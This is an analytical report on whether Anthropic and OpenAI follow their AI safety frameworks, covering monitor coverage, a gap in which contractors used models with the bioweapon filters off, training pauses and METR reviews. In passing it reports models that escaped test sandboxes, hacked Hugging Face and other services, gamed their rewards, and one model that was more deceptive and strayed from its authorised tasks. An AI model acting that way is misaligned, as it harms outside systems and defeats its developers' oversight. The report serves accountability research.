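Comparisons of monitoring coverage can mislead. Anthropic's fuller monitor processed roughly half of the text from its staff's AI agents at some point, according to ai.rud.is, while OpenAI described its internal monitoring of Astra and similar models as universal. But Anthropic's figure is for mid-July, and by the end of August the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. The two monitors may also differ greatly in how much they catch.

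Anthropic tested a system whose first stage flags suspicious actions and whose second stage removes false alarms before anyone reviews the rest. Mowshowitz noted that the first stage mostly performed very well. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the cases that the first stage had correctly flagged. A company that published only the first stage's results would make the whole system look much better than it was.

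Developers could make their results comparable by giving the same outside testers equal time to attack each model and by agreeing on what counts as a harmful answer. Until they do, a company's figures are mainly useful for judging whether its own safeguards have improved, and only if it keeps its tests equally demanding.

### Eleven months without filters for contractors

Anthropic uses contractors to chat with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from then until April 2026, the classifiers were inactive for every conversation on the platforms these contractors use. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz each give the same totals after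 working through the 186-page Risk Report.

A setting meant only for internal use caused the fault. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no warnings from this traffic. The lack of alerts may have made it seem that there were no dangerous requests.

Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even people at the CB-1 level, who have only basic technical training. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among its ASL-3 protections. That may have been accurate for customers who had asked for an exemption, but it was wrong for the contractors, who were exempt in effect and whom Anthropic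 had not vetted.

After finding the problem, Anthropic looked for harm it might have missed by running Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period to flag harmful biological content. (Ai.rud.is says the search covered retained transcripts, which would matter if the company had not kept them all.) Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 had neither explanation.

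Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes meaningful help with a weapon would take sustained interaction.

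This review is reassuring, but staff could examine only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the conclusion depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The red-teaming transcripts could help to estimate that, since Anthropic knew that these contractors were trying to obtain dangerous material. The share of their attempts that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would give a rough idea of its miss rate for other users.

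The sample of 30 was also small. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random draw of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Bad intent is hardest to recognise among red-teamers, because their job was to ask for harmful things.

Mowshowitz disputes the assumption about short conversations. Someone who lacks only one or two pieces of a project might benefit substantially from a single exchange. Anthropic's argument is stronger for beginners who need help at every stage, whom ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop, than for people who already have most of the skills.

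Anthropic also corrected its February assessment, which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" (The Next Web shortened this to "very low"). It now considers the February risk to have been low. This does not contradict its belief that the gap probably caused no harm, because the rating concerns what could have happened while the classifiers were off, whereas the review concerns what did happen. As Mowshowitz pointed out, these ratings have no strict definitions, so readers cannot tell how much the estimate rose.

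In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another failure on the contractor platforms, but only after a tip from outside the company. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz adds that the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

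### What the correction is worth as evidence

The contractor gap weakens the case for judging developers by their reports on their own practice. Anthropic's February report described the protections in place on its models in far more detail than a framework would. It was still wrong about an important part of the company's conduct, apparently because the people who wrote it did not know about the gap. A more honest or more detailed report by the same people would have contained the same mistake. Anthropic later admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

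Williams and Freund had observed that Anthropic's Risk Reports still relied largely on self-reporting, and two outside reviews of the reports did not address the biological safeguards. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report's section on misalignment.

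The correction is nevertheless strong evidence of another kind of practice, that of investigating and disclosing failures. Someone at Anthropic noticed that the protection was missing, and the company searched eleven months of conversations, published the numbers, and revised a rating that had made it look better. A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish these details, which embarrassed Anthropic and gave critics something specific to use against it.

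Anthropic's earlier admissions were less damaging. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under its safety framework, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. These disclosures show some willingness to check compliance, but the contractor gap tested that willingness much more.

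A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much the disclosure should raise an observer's confidence that a developer checks its safeguards seriously. Suppose a serious developer with a gap of this kind would find and publish it half the time, and a careless one only 5% of the time. If the observer starts at even odds, publication raises the probability that the developer is serious to 91%. Silence from a developer with such a gap lowers it only to 34%, because serious developers also miss problems. Outsiders usually don't know whether a silent developer has a gap at all, so its silence should change their estimate even less.

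Published reports are evidence of how a company treats the failures it finds, but not of how many it has. Anthropic wrote that the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found one in a different area, and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

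The disclosures could also be selective. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved moderately after he read the August report, on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst incidents. That assumption warrants some caution. Anthropic's misalignment chapter includes a review that the company asked Claude to write, with access to internal messages and documents. The review called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. Publishing them is further evidence of openness, although readers still cannot judge the redacted incident for themselves.

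The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Counting disclosed failures would therefore make Anthropic look the least careful of the leading developers, when it may only be the most forthcoming. Anthropic said it disclosed the gap partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem. Those developers could briefly state whether their filters run on the conversations of contractors, employees and outside testers, who vets anyone exempt, and when they last checked.

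## Delays, pauses and withheld models

A developer that postpones a model gives up time and revenue, so a delay can be more convincing evidence than the company's own report on its safeguards. But a delay need not result from a safety framework. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Anthropic had no safety framework at the time.

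### How to tell what caused a delay

An attributed delay is a delay that a developer blames on a framework trigger, a condition in its framework that obliges it to act. Five questions help to check such a claim. Did the developer write the condition down before the event? Did it publicly declare that the condition had been met? Did the framework require the action, or only allow it? Did the developer lose anything by acting? Could an incident or a commercial motive explain the delay just as well?

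A delay is framework-triggered if a condition written beforehand required it and the developer declared that condition met. It is incident-prompted if no such condition required it and the developer was reacting to a specific failure. A delay with neither cause is discretionary. Some cases are unclear because the public accounts conflict or leave out a fact needed to classify the delay.

A delay is weaker evidence that a company will stick to its framework if the company lost little by waiting or had other reasons to wait. Such a delay shows little about what the company would do under pressure.

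Anthropic's framework now requires very few delays. The February 2026 rewrite removed what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic expressly promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the other, all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. In November, Anthropic concluded that even Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold.

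In all other situations, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing". It could keep that promise and release every model on schedule, so a pause is not evidence that the promise constrained it. The policy could still require a delay indirectly, because Anthropic also promises to keep certain protections in place and might have to hold a model back until they work.

Counting withheld models can overstate developers' caution, because some of those models were never meant to be released. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which staff used heavily and which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

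### Astra in August and September 2026

Two separate events slowed OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name. Astra had no part in the attack, but early in August its test results raised the possibility that it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

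After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let workloads resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

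On 18 August, OpenAI gave an ambiguous explanation for the two-week training pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons to slow down, without attributing the pause to either. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A reader could reasonably have concluded that the capability threshold had stopped OpenAI's training.

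OpenAI gave more detail on 1 September, writing that after the Hugging Face attack it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. Fortune (2026) made the same distinction between causes a week later, reporting that the attack led to the training pause and the evidence about Astra led to further security restrictions.

The September account is more plausible, because the pause covered OpenAI's latest models in general, while the finding of 7 August concerned only Astra. The pause's start date would help to settle the question, but neither of the company's posts gives it. OpenAI reached the finding on the night of 6 August, so a pause that began earlier could not have resulted from it.

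The finding did lead to other restrictions. OpenAI already required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to meet them. These restrictions, and the part of the release delay they caused, are framework-triggered because OpenAI had written the threshold more than a year earlier, publicly declared that Astra might have reached it, and cited its framework when it acted.

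It is less certain how much the framework required. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as at release. The online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had "not yet specified" its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to act on Astra but could largely choose how, and it paused some of the work and continued the rest.

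OpenAI never publicly described Astra as a Critical model with inadequate safeguards, so the framework's strictest rule, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, never visibly applied. On 7 August the company had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, so it could argue that the rule was not yet in force. On 1 September it declared the threshold met and, in the same post, judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

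On 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical, OpenAI had also restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra. The restart complied with the halt rule if OpenAI had specified its safeguards by then, and it probably had, given how much it had already built. But OpenAI did not disclose when it privately changed its assessment from "cannot rule out" to "meets", so outsiders cannot check the order of events.

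OpenAI's reason for holding back that run is unclear. In August it linked the hold to both the attack and the threshold. In September it wrote that it had been setting higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. It had also said that its new approach went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, so some of this restraint may have exceeded what the framework required.

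OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the restrictions, but did not say how much was due to the attack and how much to the threshold. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI said only that it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release over several weeks, and on 1 September that it planned to make the model available soon. Without the original release date, nobody outside the company can calculate how many days the framework added.

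### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training again within a month. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

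An incident prompted this pause, but OpenAI had already published a rule for such cases, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Under the procedures it announced on 18 August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers only the activity that set off the alert, so stopping the most capable models for eleven days went well beyond it.

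The reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra are harder to classify. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

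Poor alignment is not a capability threshold, which suggests that the decision was discretionary. But OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions, including a very high standard of alignment. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar abilities, the framework may have prohibited its release because it failed the alignment tests. Jain referred to company standards, which is consistent with both a discretionary decision and one the framework required.

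The case is better evidence of cost than Astra in one respect, because OpenAI gave up a planned release month. But OpenAI also had a stronger commercial motive to shelve the model. Businesses have little use for an agent that deceives them and ignores its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same.

### Anthropic before November

Anthropic's most prominent restriction fell outside its framework. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. According to a passage of the card quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

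On a pessimistic reading of that sentence, a commenter there wrote, the policy had failed to block a dangerous release. The commenter preferred the view that Anthropic was worried about specific threats of a kind the policy was not designed for. These readings are compatible. Anthropic withheld a model that was unusually good at cyberattacks, which its policy could not have required because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

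*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Claude Fable 5, a widely available model of the same class, came out on 9 June, about two months after the April announcement, so Amodei seems to have counted from before the announcement. Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February, so the four months may include time the company would have spent on the model anyway.

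Anthropic had slowed some of its work before then without announcing it. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for roughly a month, and found problems with over 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic disclosed both episodes on 31 August. Neither was triggered by its safety framework, and both suggest that the list of announced delays may be incomplete.

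The same disclosure covered a pause prompted by incidents. Anthropic had reported unauthorised access to real systems on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar episode with Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August. After these incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training. The company told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

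Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, partly because of these incidents. The incidents did not lead to a delay. Anthropic's framework commits it to assessing this risk but does not tie a pause to any particular rating.

### The delays announced on 30 November

Press accounts of Amodei's 30 November essay differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported a training delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined the two into a six-week delay of the model's release.

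Amodei had announced three separate decisions. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches. It  delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei gave no length for these last two delays in the passage that Johnson quoted.

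The pretraining delay is discretionary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models and did not yet meet it. Anthropic therefore adopted the requirement at about the time it delayed pretraining. Amodei added that neither an incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted the delay. On 2 December, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page still listed the July version as current, and that version requires pretraining to wait for such a standard only in the two situations involving competitors.

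A commenter on the posted article asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them, in which case the pause would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that faking a pause after announcing it so publicly would invite a whistleblower. That makes an outright lie less likely, but the objection still stands, because the company may give up little in a real delay if it has other good uses for the same chips.

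Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike Astra's release delay, this one has a stated length and a before and after to compare, but outsiders still cannot confirm that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the delay. It had listed its shares on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and a newly public company might want to look responsible, although its investors might dislike a late product. Amodei was open about another motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation to slow AI development and presented Anthropic's voluntary actions as showing that it believed in those principles. Anthropic may sincerely want to set an example and also benefit from laws that make its competitors follow it.

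The limit on internal deployment looks discretionary, since Amodei described it as a precaution during testing and mentioned no threshold. The pause in general release is more closely tied to the framework, and it is harder to classify as required or voluntary. In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its first ones. If protections on the new models would have fallen below that level, the policy effectively required the company to wait. But Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet at "the standard that we believe more capable models require", which suggests that Anthropic wanted stronger classifiers than its policy required.

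The table gives the classification of each case, leaving out the two quality problems that Anthropic fixed in the spring.

| Case | Trigger written beforehand and declared met | Framework required the action | Stated length | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude held back | No framework existed | No | About six months | Discretionary |
| Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | No | No | Four months, by Amodei's count | Discretionary |
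| OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack | No | No | Two weeks | Prompted by an incident |
| Restrictions on Astra's development and release from 7 August | Yes, at first as "cannot rule out" | Yes, but OpenAI chose the measures | "Several weeks" | Framework-triggered |
| OpenAI's largest training run held until 28 August | In part | Unclear | Not stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pause after the July incidents | No | No | "Several weeks" for riskier training | Prompted by an incident |
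| OpenAI's pause from 20 September | No | No | Eleven days | Prompted by an incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Not publicly | Possibly | Release abandoned | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | No | At least six weeks | Discretionary |
| Anthropic's pause in general release | Not publicly | Possibly | Until classifiers improve | Unclear |
| Anthropic's limit on internal deployment | No | No | Not stated | Discretionary |

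A safety framework clearly triggered only one of the eleven cases, though promises in other frameworks that have not been triggered may be just as binding. The table also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic often delay models for reasons outside their frameworks, so an unexplained delay is weak evidence that a framework caused it.

### Frameworks or a shared shock

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their reinforcement learning, increased their automated monitoring and brought in METR to examine what had gone wrong. By 2 September, Anthropic had become the second of the leading AI developers to reveal a temporary training pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Someone looking for substantive convergence might take these responses as evidence that similar frameworks had started to produce similar conduct.

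Similar incidents explain the pauses better than the companies' frameworks do. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered within weeks of each other that their models had attacked real systems. The discoveries were not independent, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning that rewarded models for cheating, so pausing that stage of training was an obvious response whatever their frameworks contained.

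They were also under the same outside pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Meta disclosed an incident of its own, and lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the congressman's website.

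OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's doesn't, so if the frameworks had caused the pauses, only OpenAI should have paused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pauses 90% of the time if its framework covers a danger and 10% of the time, for ordinary reasons, if the framework doesn't. Both companies would then pause in 9% of cases. If each instead had a 70% chance of pausing in response to a shared shock, both would pause in 49% of cases. On these numbers, the fact that both paused would favour the shared shock by more than five to one.

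This calculation assumes that only one of the explanations is true, but both can be. OpenAI's extra measures for Astra are the best evidence that its safety framework had a separate effect. The company had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, and it restricted Astra further when the model approached a threshold. General alarm about rogue agents does not easily explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than GPT-5.6 Sol.

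Even so, OpenAI might have restricted Astra without a framework. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, although no cyber threshold required it to, and OpenAI had at least as much reason to be careful a few weeks after its models had hacked another company. The framework may have influenced how early OpenAI acted, or how much of Astra's development the restrictions covered. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have done the same if the hack had not happened.

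Rapid progress is another shared cause, which complicates the comparison. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of AI's advance since roughly the summer as one reason for slowing down. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research when it explained its August pause. Frameworks are supposed to make companies respond to such progress, so companies whose models improved together would act alike if their frameworks were effective, but they would also do so if their frameworks were ineffective and their executives were equally worried.

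Outsiders would learn most from a delay that a published rule required when nothing had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, made a related point to Nolan when he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic took a small step in that direction in November, when it announced that it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Because the rule applies whether or not there has been an incident, it could provide a cleaner test than any of the delays so far, provided that Anthropic publishes when each model finished training and when the research began.

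## What outsiders found when they checked

Most of the evidence so far comes from developers' accounts of themselves. A few outside evaluators have checked these accounts by reading internal documents and questioning staff, usually on terms the company set. They have mostly examined whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. Other outsiders have compared what a company published with the wording of its framework, and accusations of broken promises have tended to come from them.

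### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It reasoned that the model was not close to fully automating AI research, the field Anthropic understands best and treats as an early sign of automation in other fields. Most of its tests for this had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

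METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, drew on non-public material. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR could also question staff in a shared Slack channel.

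The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would therefore have given the same result whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR concluded that such answers could not show that the ability was very unlikely.

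Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person had been answering a different question, but the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk.

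The survey's title included the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might encourage low answers. Its own experiments with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

METR needed inside access to find the missing answer and the leading wording, but the largest gap in the argument was visible in the public report. Anthropic treated full automation as the point of danger, but METR replied that progress could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction.

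METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original Risk Report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. An observer who judged Anthropic only by whether its conclusion was right would therefore have overrated the work behind it.

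The review also gave Anthropic a reason to correct its report. METR prepared a second version of its review because it expected the company to disclose the missing answer. It had expected similar revisions in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026).

### More access and heavier redaction

Anthropic could veto METR's May review, but it let METR publish it without redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. OpenAI kept similar control in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use a version of the model without its usual restrictions and read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

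Such arrangements can also limit comparisons between companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR saw inside four developers but "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". According to a reader's comment on the report, METR admitted in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. The comment may be harsher than the footnote.

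Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR would publish its results, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto publication. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, published five days later, did not benefit from this access. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under the old terms, relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

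On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This challenges the capability determination on which some of the policy's obligations depend, but it is not a finding that Anthropic broke its policy.

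According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the companion assessment estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly result from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had stated that week, in its share offering filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic determined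 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

METR's estimate of overall progress is directly relevant to the threshold, but its central figure is exactly at the threshold, its range extends well above and below, and its baseline period may not match the one in Anthropic's rule. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the threshold has plausibly been crossed than the claim that it has been crossed.

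Readers cannot settle the matter themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to list important evidence it could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Deeper access let METR make a better-informed judgement, but the public has to take more of it on trust.

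### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework requires such models to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

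OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supplied much of the evidence for the accusation. OpenAI had monitored staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The company wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with California law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model had not shown this ability in indirect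 tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risks, not in the column that lists the required safeguards. The words introduce the danger that a highly autonomous model could escape OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. Because the safeguards address that danger, OpenAI's account of what it intended is believable. But the requirement contains no such condition, so the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card when it released the model, instead of amending the framework beforehand.

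Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the defence depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company admitted it could not measure well. In place of a robust test, it relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark. OpenAI also treated doubt about cyber capability differently from doubt about autonomy. It applied the High cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not require the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough to need them.

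The system card also contains evidence that weakens this second judgement. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That does not prove the model could run an entire attack without direction, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming it could not.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The attack cannot show how autonomous the older GPT-5.3-Codex was, but it would make the same defence hard to use for Sol.

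Several critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but conceded that the framework's phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point but promised a technical report. The critics' July claim depended on how the threshold was interpreted, whereas they could support their February complaint with a clause and a published admission.

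### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

Critics similarly cited Anthropic's own announcements as evidence against it. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a risk discussion when "we publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company missed the deadline for doing so.

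Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. But it also announced that many of its launch partners, a group that included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving them access was a public deployment, the discussion came weeks late.

The policy did not define "publicly deploy". In the model's system card, Anthropic cited the clause containing this phrase when explaining its risk analysis, which suggests it regarded the April release as a public deployment. That release was also restricted, extending access to more than 40 further organisations. According to the post, there is no principled reason to count the later release but not the earlier one.

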